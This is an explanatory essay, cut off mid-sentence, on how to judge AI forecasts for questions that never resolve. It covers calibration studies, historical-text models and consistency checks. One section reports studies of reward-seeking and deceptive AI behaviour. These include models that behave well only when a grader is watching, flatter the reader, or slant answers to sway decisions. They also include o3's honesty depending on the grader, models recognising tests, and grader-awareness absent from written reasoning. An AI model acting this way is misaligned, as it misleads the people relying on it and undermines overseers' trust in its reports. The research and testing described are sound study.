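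The training reward was a one-point bonus for a correct answer plus a version of the Brier score: 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, where *q* is the stated probability. The bonus doesn't depend on *q*, so it gave the model no reason to misstate its confidence. Adding it reduced how often the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence from about 40% of the time to about 4%, because a correct guess on a hard question earned too little without it.

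The trained model, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), became competitive with much larger ones on 302 test questions from news outlets it had not trained on. Its calibration also improved on three benchmarks that don't involve forecasting: SimpleQA (factual knowledge), GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) and MMLU-Pro. This agrees with the biology study, and a shared base rate is a less likely explanation here because these benchmarks weren't built to match the training questions. But a model can become calibrated on an exam by learning to recognise which facts it knows, and that skill may not help it judge what the cancelled programme would have achieved, since nobody knows the answer.

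Some of the improvement from training did not carry over to a different question format. In a smaller experiment, Chandak and colleagues trained one version of the model on yes/no questions, another on open-ended ones and a third on a mixture. They tested all three on new open-ended questions, using the score above, on which higher is better and a forecaster who claims no confidence gets 0. The model scored −0.009 before training. Training on yes/no questions raised this only to 0.004, while the mixture raised it to 0.065 and open-ended questions alone to 0.086. Training on open-ended questions also failed to improve forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus. All of these questions were about future events, so a record on one format may be weak evidence of skill on another, even when the subject is the same.

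The team also tested the model on yes/no questions about dates as late as 2028. Because these had no outcomes yet, the team checked whether the model's probabilities were consistent with each other, using a method explained in a later section. The summary lists improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of consistency after training, but the detailed results show 15% and 4%. The model's probabilities for a question and its opposite became less consistent. Training on scored questions may also teach a model to give answers its grader favors, which the next section discusses.

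### Confidence about unsolved problems

Open mathematical conjectures are closer to questions that never resolve, because nobody knows the answer when the AI states its confidence. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues describe asking ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes using calculus. They asked for problems that the model had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions, half of them little known and half moderately well known. For each, the model gave the probability that it would find a complete proof or a counterexample. Over the next three weeks, the same family of models tried all 100, with access to search and computing tools.

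The researchers then removed 13 problems. Eight had already been solved before the model gave its probabilities, two of them by the model itself while it was preparing the list. For two more, the model's solution exploited a condition missing from the wording and didn't answer the intended question. The other three had no clear true-or-false statement. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, with proofs checked by the program Lean.

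| Stated chance of solving it | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The model solved nine open conjectures in three weeks, far fewer than it had predicted. Its average confidence that it would solve a problem was 62%, but it solved only 10% of them. Its Brier score was 0.351, while a forecaster who knew the success rate and said 10% every time would have scored about 0.09. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often treated a promising simplification as a nearly finished proof. For example, it reduced the problem it rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

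The ratings were more accurate as a ranking than as numerical estimates. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher rating than a randomly chosen unsolved one 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But with only nine successes, the 95% interval is roughly 52% to 91% by a standard approximation. Even that range is probably too narrow, because some problems shared a method of proof.

This result is nearly the reverse of the biology study's, in which calibration carried over but discrimination didn't. The biology models had learned from thousands of outcomes, and the new subject had the same base rate as the old ones. Nobody had given the mathematical model its success rate on open conjectures. Unresolvable questions are more like the conjectures in this respect, so the biology study gives only weak support for assuming that an AI's probabilities on them will be roughly calibrated.

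A single unsolved conjecture doesn't show that the model's confidence in it was wrong. Something with a 60% chance of success fails 40% of the time, so the evidence has to come from the pattern across many problems. The outcome also depended on effort, which the researchers did not hold fixed across problems. Other people solved three more of the problems after the model had given its probabilities, so at least those three were solvable. The model might have solved some of the 78 with more time, but it would have needed to solve about 45 to justify its average confidence. A stronger model may do that, and it would then look better calibrated even if it was no better at judging its own abilities.

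The model also picked the problems, and kept only those it rated at 50% or more. If its ratings were partly guesswork, this would have favoured the problems it overrated. Someone who asks an AI which of many questions it can answer most confidently, and then relies on those answers, faces the same selection effect. The study also has no evidence about the model's probabilities below 50%, which could be more accurate.

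### Forecasts from old text

None of these studies tests forecasts over decades. A hindcast could do so without the wait. If a model is trained only on text written up to 1913, its forecast for 1938 is a 25-year forecast that researchers can score today. (The *Hindcast* benchmark uses the word differently, for replaying recent prediction markets to modern models with an archive of old news.) *Hindcast* points out that questions that are safe for this year's models may appear in the training data of next year's. This isn't a problem for a model whose training text stops at 1913.

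Researchers have to train such models from scratch. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that a modern model can write convincingly as someone from the past when told to, and further training on old text doesn't remove what it already knows. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a set of Polish historical models, lists several earlier projects, including Ranke-4B. The table compares Ranke-4B with three others (a token is a word or part of a word).

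| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | From 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| DatedGPT | Each year from 2013 to 2024 | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion tokens per version |

Tests of the models with the earliest training cutoffs mostly measure surprise, meaning how low a probability the model assigns to a description of an event. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) measures it for 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. For TypewriterLM and similar models, surprise was higher for events after their cutoffs than for earlier ones, while a modern model showed no such rise. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a similar test of talkie. In a passage quoted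 in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, it reports that surprise rose most for events in the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off.

These results show that the cutoffs mostly work, but they aren't forecasting scores. A 1913 model might assign a low probability to a report of a Moon landing because it rates such a trip as unlikely, or because the report contains unfamiliar words. A hindcast would have to ask for probabilities of events that happened and events that didn't. Luo and colleagues suggest this kind of retrospective forecasting for future work, and Talkie's creators say they will develop tests of how forecasts get worse over longer horizons. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie called a second world war unlikely and described steamships and railroads in 2026. Without probabilities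 on many questions, such predictions can't show whether Talkie is calibrated.

Later text can leak into these models in several ways. Libraries add modern notes to scanned books. Some catalogues date a journal by its first issue, so volumes from decades later can pass a filter for text written before 1913. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to such misdated volumes. Talkie also showed later knowledge when it correctly named the US president of 1936. Teaching a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern ideas. A modern AI judged Talkie's answers during that training, according to the model's web page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. TypewriterLM's makers tried to avoid this problem by allowing only answers made of words from an old source passage, plus common words such as "the".

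Asking the models about events after their cutoffs reveals few leaks. The conversational version of TypewriterLM that recalled the most gave a correct date and description for 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. But it did so for only 6% of the events before its cutoff, so it might recall few of the later events that were in its training data. Talkie recalled 35% of earlier events. Even one leak can affect many forecasts, since text that reveals who was president in 1936 also gives information about the election and the policies that followed.

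Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, measured how much training on later text can inflate a score. Their models read 61,290 news headlines about companies and judged whether each was good or bad for the next day's share price. When a model's training text ended before the year of the headline, a typical change in its judgment went with a change of 0.283 percentage points in the next day's return. For the 2024 model, which had read later text, the change in return was 0.330 points, about 17% higher. Wars and elections leave far more traces in later writing than one day's share price does, so the inflation could be much larger in a hindcast over decades.

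Question writers can also leak information. Someone writing questions today for a model with a 1913 training cutoff knows that a shooting in Sarajevo mattered and that many crises of the time came to nothing. Taking the questions from predictions and debates printed before the cutoff would reduce this problem.

The models' limited ability is harder to fix, because little old text survives in digital form. On an easy test of school science, TypewriterLM answers 43% of questions correctly, Talkie 56%, and a modern model with 4 billion parameters 77%. Guessing gets about 25%. If TypewriterLM failed to foresee the 1930s, the reason could be that nobody could have foreseen them or that the model reasons badly. We also couldn't infer from its failure how well today's best systems forecast the 2050s, especially since *Is Capability a Liability?* found that the ranking of models can reverse at long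 horizons.

Two steps would make hindcasts with weak models more informative. First, researchers should compare the probabilities that a historical model gives to several ready-made outcomes, rather than ask it to write a forecast. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Chronologic* that models trained only on historical text beat the others at giving high probability to answers that fit their period, but wrote worse answers than commercial models did. Second, researchers should compare Talkie with its modern twin, which has the same design and was trained with the same amount of computing. If the twin is just as bad at forecasting events after its own cutoff, over the same horizon, Talkie's small size is a more likely cause of its poor forecasts than its old training text.

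## Testing whether the AI answers differently when no score will follow

The experiments on transfer can't show how an AI behaves when it knows nobody will ever check its answer. The funder needs some reason to think the AI answers the question about the cancelled research programme as carefully and honestly as it answers questions about next month's news.

### Two AIs with the same record

Suppose one AI always states the probability it believes. Another does so only when it expects a score, and otherwise says whatever it thinks the reader would like to hear. On the 400 scored questions they give identical answers, so the record can't tell the funder which of them it is using. By Bayes' rule,

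odds of honesty after the record = odds before × (chance of this record from an honest AI ÷ chance of it from a score-seeking one).

The ratio in brackets is 1, so if the funder started with odds of 3 to 1 that the AI is honest, the odds are still 3 to 1 after 400 or even 40,000 perfect answers.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge whether the predicted footage looks good. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the AI must in some sense know about the tampering. Its developers therefore add a component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on simple cases in which people are confident of the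 answer.

Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts what the AI knows into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the footage would conclude. They agree whenever people can tell what happened, so the training doesn't favour either. When the footage has been faked to hide a theft, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator says the diamond is safe. If the people labelling the training cases make a mistake, the human simulator does better in training because it copies the mistake.

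Events settle forecasting questions, so an AI that merely repeated its reader's beliefs would score badly whenever the reader was wrong. A good record on questions whose outcomes surprised people therefore rules out an AI that always repeats those beliefs. But it doesn't rule out an AI that predicts events when it expects a question to resolve and repeats its reader's beliefs when it doesn't.

Opinions differ on how likely that mixture is. One reason for optimism is that an AI that has already formed a view can state it without also modelling the reader. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate directly, although they want a method that works even in the worst case. According to a less hopeful account of the same problem in Astral Codex Ten, the AI might as well flip a coin between the truth and the questioner's opinion if both earn the same reward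 throughout training. Developers also train most chatbots partly on checkable results and partly on people's ratings of their answers, so most have practised both telling the truth and matching the questioner's opinion. A question with no outcome looks more like the conversations that people rated, which is a reason to worry that the AI will answer it with the questioner's opinion.

### Less effort, pleasing the reader, and slanting

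An AI could answer differently when no score will follow because it puts in less effort, tells readers what they would like to hear, or slants its answer to influence a decision. Suppose that with full effort the AI would give a cancelled programme a 40% chance of having succeeded.

| Cause | Possible answer | What to vary to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort | 50%, after one search instead of twenty | How much searching and reasoning the AI has to do |
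| Pleasing the reader | 20%, because the funder hopes it was right to cancel | Who seems to be asking, and what they hope for |
| Slanting | 70%, so that the funder pays for the new programme | What seems to depend on the answer |

Reduced effort is the easiest of these to deal with. Minding Our Way's *Calibration tools & perverse incentives* describes how keeping a record leads its author to check whether he really believes a prediction after stating it but before writing it down. Someone who keeps no record may skip that check. A user can often count the searches an AI ran and the sources it read for an unscored question, compare those counts with the ones for scored questions, and insist on the same procedure for both.

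Pleasing the reader is harder to spot because the answer may be well researched and well written. Astral Codex Ten caricatures this as an AI that, when asked for a superintelligent insight, blames all problems on a group the person already dislikes. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely do unintended things to score well on tasks, such as downplaying issues. In an informal experiment, GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that AI alignment will be solved before 2040 changed depending on whether the prompt said the audience was researchers or policymakers, and whether it asked the AI to reassure them. But the experimenter collected only eight answers per version of the prompt. If such answers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that sample can reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

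An AI will slant an answer only if it cares what happens as a result. Scoring is a limited defence against this even when a question will resolve, because a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose depositors trust an AI so much that whatever chance of collapse it gives a bank becomes the true chance. If the AI says 50%, its expected Brier score is 0.25. If it says 95%, its expected score improves to 0.0475, but the bank almost certainly collapses. Saying 5% would score just as well and probably save the bank, so the score gives the AI no reason to choose 5% over 95%.

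*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) proves that proper scoring rules fail to deter this kind of manipulation, and proposes combining scores with audits. For example, an auditor might subpoena a financial institution's documents to check whether it misreported a figure, and penalize it if it did. Audits could also be useful for questions that never resolve, because an auditor can compare the answer with what the forecaster knew without waiting for an outcome. For an AI, the auditor would examine its working notes and internal activity.

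### Evidence on reward-seeking

Developers train AI models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and a grader rewards the better ones. A reward-seeking model bases its actions on what the grader rewards, even where users or developers want something else. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from cheating. A model that could cheat on a programming test, but refrains because a grader would probably catch it, is reward-seeking even though its behaviour is fine. Meinke worries that such models behave well under oversight but may stop when they predict that the grader is absent or easy to fool. An AI asked a question that will never resolve can infer that at least one kind of grader is absent.

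Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test for this by changing what a model believes about its grader. They take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy reads that the grader prefers one style of Python code and that users prefer another. The other copy reads the reverse. Both then do ordinary coding tasks, and the researchers calculate

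share of tasks done in style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B − share done in style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A.

A positive result means the model gives the answer the grader favors. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the model can't just be imitating a description of such behavior.

The researchers set the two preferences against each other because, in early trials, models that learned only what one party wanted tended to assume that other parties wanted it too. A model might therefore adopt the grader's style to please users. They checked the method on three models trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

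They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On questions of coding style, the model's tendency to side with the grader over others generally rose during training. Another test made the model choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to be honest. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when they said it rewarded honesty. A late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. So late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it was told the grader rewarded.

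In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect seen in o3. This was one person's project on a training course, so it is weaker evidence than the original study, but it suggests that the result depends on the model or on how its developer trained it.

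Varied training may be part of the explanation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts in training, divided evenly among the kinds of task. It gets 1,000 attempts to learn the methods specific to each kind if there are ten kinds, but only ten attempts if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards may help with every task, so the model can practise that on all 10,000 attempts in both cases. By this argument, a general-purpose chatbot is more likely to be reward-seeking than a small model trained only to forecast.

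These two works give reasons to test an AI forecaster, but neither is a test of forecasting, so we can't tell from them how often a forecaster would slant an unscored answer or by how much. Højmark and colleagues studied coding tasks and warn that a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another. Apollo Research's prediction is about training in general.

Training can also make an AI's answers differ from its beliefs even when the AI isn't acting strategically. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied models choosing between a familiar action, such as using a key, and an alternative, such as using a hammer. Before reinforcement learning, the models hedged between the two. Afterwards they chose much better, closing 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible strategy, but the probabilities they gave to each action no longer matched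 the ideal belief. This is because always choosing the action more likely to work earns more reward than hedging. If the key works 70% of the time and the hammer works the other 30%, a model that uses the key 70% of the time and the hammer 30% of the time succeeds 58% of the time, while one that always uses the key succeeds 70% of the time.

A proper scoring rule avoids this because it makes 70% the best answer. The study's other result, that reward can't strengthen an action the model hardly ever tries, applies more widely. When the hammer was rarely the right choice, training cut the small probability the model gave it by between a quarter and a half. An answer such as "the evidence can't settle this" is seldom rewarded on questions that do resolve, so a model might stop giving it and have trouble recovering it for the questions where it is correct.

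### What people do when accuracy isn't the only reward

Human forecasters also respond to rewards other than accuracy. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Forecasters have a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain, because people blame them for unexpected rain but treat unexpected sunshine as good luck. If the true chance is 5%, saying 20% raises the expected Brier score only from 0.0475 to 0.07, which still looks excellent. Anyone can discover the bias by counting how often it rains after a 20% forecast, but if no one could observe rain, the forecaster could keep exaggerating unnoticed.

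Concern for reputation can push economic forecasters toward the consensus or away from it. A forecaster who is wrong alone looks worse than one who is wrong along with everyone else, so a newcomer may do well to stay close to the consensus. But the forecaster who comes closest gets the publicity, which can reward an unusual forecast. Suppose 50 forecasters all predict growth of 2%, and actual growth is normally distributed around 2% with a standard deviation of one point. Another forecaster who also says 2% has about a 2% chance of being picked out as the best. One who says 3% will be the closest if growth exceeds 2.5%, which has a 31% chance of happening, but the expected squared error is twice as large. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Lamont, 2002) found that forecasters made more extreme predictions as they became older and more established.

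Exaggeration can also win a contest with a single prize when the events are independent. Suppose 100 people forecast four independent events, each with a 60% chance of happening. If 99 of them say 60% for every event and one says 100%, that person wins whenever all four events happen, which is 13% of the time. Each of the others has about a 1% chance of winning. Yet the exaggerator's expected Brier score is worse, at 0.40 compared with 0.24 for the others. A developer who trains a hundred versions of a model and releases the one that does best on a short test is running a similar contest, and may release an exaggerator even if no version was trying to win.

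Good incentives don't guarantee honest answers. In economics experiments that paid people under a rule designed to make honest reporting the best strategy, participants tended to report probabilities closer to 50% than those the experimenters had given them. Telling them more about how the payments worked made this worse. An AI might also respond to a scoring scheme in ways the theory doesn't predict, so its behavior is worth testing.

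### Scoring a random share of the questions

The outcomes of some questions can be found, but only with a lot of work. Suppose the funder has old reports on 200 completed programmes and needs a day per programme to work out whether it met its goals. The funder could ask the AI about all 200, then draw 20 at random and check only those.

Let *r* be the share of questions that get checked, here 0.1. If the reward for each checked answer is multiplied by 1/*r*, the expected reward on every question is

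*r* × (1/*r*) × score = score,

the same as if the funder had checked everything. The AI has to answer before the draw and must have no way of predicting it.

The AI would do best to state its real probability even without the multiplication, since a tenth of a proper score is still proper. But the multiplication affects how much effort is worthwhile. Suppose extra research improves the expected score by *g* and takes effort equivalent to *c* points of score. If a fraction *r* of the questions is checked, the research is worth doing under the unscaled reward only if *rg* > *c*. With *g* at 0.03, *c* at 0.01 and a tenth of the questions checked, the expected gain is only 0.003, so an AI that responds to reward won't do the research. Multiplying the reward by ten restores the expected gain to 0.03.

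The multiplication also limits slanting. Suppose the AI gets some outside benefit from a higher answer, equal to *k* times the amount *d* by which it exaggerates. With the scaled reward it does best by maximising

*kd* − *d*²,

which gives *d* = *k*/2. Without scaling, it maximises *kd* − *rd*², which gives *d* = *k*/(2*r*). If *k* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.1, the AI exaggerates by 5 percentage points under the scaled reward and by 50 under the unscaled one. So random scoring with the right multiplier can keep a slant small, but it can't remove one altogether. The same is true of scoring every question, because the first few points of exaggeration cost almost nothing when the penalty is squared.

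Scaling makes the rewards much noisier. If Brier scores average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.15, checking a tenth of the answers and multiplying their scores by ten makes the variance per question about 14 times as large. A developer would need about 14 times as many questions to get an equally precise average, but would check only about 1.4 times as many answers, because only a tenth are checked.

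The draw also has to be random. Skipping programmes whose reports are long or badly organised could let an AI learn which questions are unlikely to be checked. If it assigns a question a 1% chance of being checked, and the multiplier is still ten, the slant of 5 points grows to 50.

Rewards change an AI's habits only if the AI is still learning from them or cares about them for some other reason. A funder who rents a finished model usually can't train it, so the multiplier is mainly useful to the developer. The funder can still use the 20 checked answers as a fair sample of how accurate the AI was on all 200.

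### Scored twins and altered instructions

The funder can pair its unscored question with a scored one that looks as similar as possible, instead of scoring a random share. A good match for the cancelled programme would be a completed one of about the same size in the same field. The funder would give the AI the completed programme's file only up to the stage at which the other was cancelled, and ask whether the completed programme met its goals. It could then compare how many searches the AI made for each question, how much evidence it cited and how confident it was.

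A difference within one pair might only reflect differences between the two programmes, so the funder needs many pairs to find a pattern. If the AI is consistently more flattering about programmes whose results nobody can check, or reads half as many documents about them, the funder should trust its unscored answers less than its forecasting record alone would justify.

In a cleaner experiment, researchers give identical questions to two copies of the AI, telling one that its answers will count towards its record and the other that they won't. They can keep both statements true by leaving the second copy's answers out of the record, and still measure both copies' accuracy privately. If the difference between the two copies' Brier scores on each question has a standard deviation of 0.15, the researchers need about 440 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that the second copy's scores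 are worse by an average of 0.02.

Some of these tests don't need an outcome, so the funder can run them on the cancelled programme itself. It could ask the question many times in fresh conversations, sometimes saying it is the body that cancelled the programme and sometimes leaving out who is asking. If the answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, about 63 answers to each version would reliably reveal a shift of 5 points. Who is asking doesn't affect whether the programme would have worked, so unless the asker's identity gives the AI real information, most of any shift would come from sycophancy. The funder could also change what depends on the answer, for example by saying that the new programme already has its funding.

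If the AI's answers change when no score will follow, that is good evidence of a problem, but unchanged answers are weaker evidence of honesty, because a capable AI may recognise the test or not believe what it reads. Højmark and colleagues describe giving GPT-5.5 a prompt in which a grader and users wanted different things. GPT-5.5 treated the prompt as a test and wrote code in the style that users preferred. Largely for this reason, they trained models on documents instead of putting instructions in the prompt. Researchers could adapt their method to forecasting by teaching one copy of a model that graders reward confident answers while users want cautious ones, teaching another copy the reverse, and then asking both the same unresolvable questions. This requires access to the model's weights, so the funder would have to rely on the developer or use an open model.

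Reading the AI's written reasoning can't replace these experiments, because an AI could adjust its answer to an expected reader without writing anything about it. When researchers removed an influential source from the prompts of one forecasting model, its forecast often changed while its reasoning stayed the same. Tools that read the model's internal activity predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity contained signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one.

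### Questions the AI can recognise as unresolvable

Random scoring works only if the AI can't tell which answers someone will check. The wording of the funder's question shows that no one will check the answer, as do words like "extinct" or "morally right" in other questions. A lottery can't give such a question any chance of being scored, so *r* is zero, 1/*r* is undefined, and every answer earns the same reward. An AI can therefore answer honestly whenever a score is possible, give any answer at all to the other questions, and lose no reward.

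Telling the AI that a question will resolve when it won't is a poor solution. A capable AI may detect the lie, and would then have reason to doubt what it is told about scoring on other questions, including those where the lottery is real.

For some counterfactual questions, the funder can hide the fact that makes them unresolvable. It could take the programme's file as it stood the day before the cancellation, change the names, and mix it with 50 files on completed programmes cut off at similar stages. It would then ask the AI whether each programme met its goals. The AI would have no obvious way to tell which question can't be resolved, and the funder could score its answers to the other 50.

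This method works only if the AI doesn't recognise the programme and the file doesn't reveal that trouble was coming. The AI's answer also won't reflect whatever the funder learned on the day it cancelled the programme. If that was news of a failed experiment, the answer will be too optimistic, and the funder will have to adjust it. The method can't help with questions about human extinction or values, because they wouldn't look like ordinary forecasting questions from any earlier date. A reward for answering those would have to be based on something other than an outcome, such as agreement with other forecasters.

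## Checking an answer when no outcome will come

When no event will settle a question, the funder can still compare the AI's answer with its other answers, with related questions that do resolve, and with what other forecasters say. A badly wrong answer can pass all three comparisons, but each catches some errors, and the funder doesn't have to wait for the results.

### Consistency checks

The probabilities that a forecaster gives to related questions have to fit together. Suppose the funder asks the AI three questions about the cancelled research programme, each in a separate conversation:

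- If the programme had continued, would it have produced a working prototype? The AI says 60%.
- If it had produced a prototype, would the prototype have passed its field trial? The AI says 50%.
- If the programme had continued, would it have produced a prototype that passed its field trial? The AI says 45%.

Call the prototype A and passing the trial B. The laws of probability require that

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

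but 0.6 × 0.5 is 0.30, not 0.45. At least one of the answers must be wrong, and the funder can discover this without knowing anything about prototypes. The check doesn't reveal which answer to change. Lowering the last one to 30% would remove the conflict, and so would raising the first to 90% or the second to 75%.

An AI that had to bet at these odds would lose money for certain. The table shows a trader's gains, in dollars, from three bets against the AI.

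| Trader's bet | A and B | A only | Not A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell for $0.45 a ticket that pays $1 if both happen | −0.55 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Buy for $0.50 a ticket that pays $1 if both happen, with a refund if A does not | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Buy for $0.30 a ticket that pays $0.50 if A happens | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.30 |
| Total | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

Nobody could settle these bets on a cancelled programme, but the AI's answers conflict all the same.

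Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a test. They measure inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market maker whose prices are the AI's probabilities. If the AI gives *p* to an event and *p*′ to its opposite, the profit is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *p*′)) + √((1 − *p*)*p*′)).

Answers of 50% and 60% add up to 110% and give a profit of 0.010, which is the threshold for failing. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points but give a profit of 0.057, because the same gap produces a larger profit when the answers are closer to 0% or 100%.

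The team applied ten such rules to eight AI models, using questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. They could then check whether the more inconsistent forecasters also had worse Brier scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency predicted inaccuracy perfectly.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional rule, as in the example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
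| Conditional rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same answer to a reworded question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The paper's summary mentions correlations above 0.9 for some checks, but only one of the 40 results for individual checks is that high, and the highest of 40 is probably due partly to luck. Better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate, which could explain some of the correlation. But error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores on the two sets of questions, so the conditional rule seems to measure something more than general ability.

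An AI that answered 50% to everything would pass seven of the ten checks, including those for opposites and rewordings. It would fail the conditional rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may be one reason that rule was more informative than most.

These correlations compare one forecaster with another, so they support choosing the more consistent of two AIs, but they don't show that an AI's consistent answers are more accurate than its inconsistent ones. Forcing an AI to be consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini, replacing its answers to related questions with the consistent set that a trader would use to bet against them. The model became more consistent on the rule they enforced, but it didn't reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy.

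Correcting inconsistent answers can make one of them less accurate, as an example in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) shows. An AI says that a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These answers can't both be right, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The smallest correction moves both answers to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, this reduces the sum of the two squared errors from 0.04 to 0.025, and for a rule like this one the smallest correction can never increase that sum. But the first answer was exactly right and is now five percentage points too high, so a user who asked only the first question gets a worse answer.

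Their own method also uses the reasoning behind each answer. For every forecasting question, one model wrote related questions, such as its opposite and stricter or looser versions. GPT-5.1 answered each one separately using a search engine. A smaller model, trained for the task, then read all the answers and reasoning together and produced new probabilities. The table compares this method with other ways of improving GPT-5.1's forecasts on recent ForecastBench questions. Inconsistency here means that the probabilities of an event and its alternatives don't add up to 100%.

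| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciling the answers using the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Averaging ten answers to the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Making the smallest consistent correction | −2.8% | −100% |
| Using a model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The model without special training became perfectly consistent but less accurate. Asking the same question ten times achieved about 70% of the best method's gain in accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their method, its gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the benefit came from comparing arguments rather than numbers. The smaller model learned to do this from questions with known outcomes, so we don't know whether this skill would also improve answers about a cancelled programme.

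GPT-5.1's probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. Reconciling them reduced this gap to about 7 points.

Part of any gap comes from random variation between conversations. If each of the AI's three answers about the prototype varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the gap between the 45% answer and the product of the other two has a standard deviation of about 13 points, so a gap of 15 points would not be unusual. Asking each question 20 times and averaging the answers would reduce that standard deviation to about 3 points. The funder should also ask each question in a separate conversation, because an AI that sees all three together can make its answers consistent by multiplying two of them to get the third.

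For very small probabilities, the format of the question needs checking too. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* discuss a survey in which members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. It is worth asking an AI about such a risk in both formats.

Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. An AI that overrates every stage of the programme might give the prototype a 90% chance, the trial 80% and both together 72%. Those answers are consistent with each other, but all of them could be far too high.

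### Smaller questions that resolve

Some questions that will never resolve, or not for decades, depend on smaller ones that will resolve soon. In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues suggest arranging the questions in a tree. Their example is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The tree branches first on whether AI scores above 70% on a programming test by 2030, and then on whether the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year by 2045.

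| Test passed? | Rapid growth? | Chance of this branch | Chance of catastrophe on this branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50% × 45% = 22.5% | 20% |
| Yes | No | 50% × 55% = 27.5% | 8% |
| No | Yes | 50% × 10% = 5% | 5% |
| No | No | 50% × 90% = 45% | 1% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives an overall risk of 7.4%. The risk is 13.4% if AI passes the test and 1.4% if it doesn't.

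When the programming question resolves, the forecaster receives a score for saying 50%, but not for the 13.4% and 1.4% estimates of catastrophe risk. Another forecaster might also say 50% for the test but think the result has no bearing on catastrophe, and give a risk of 7.4% either way. The two would have identical records, but the first would now report a risk of 13.4% or 1.4%, depending on the result, while the second would still report 7.4%.

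To judge the links before anything resolves, Karger and colleagues propose dividing

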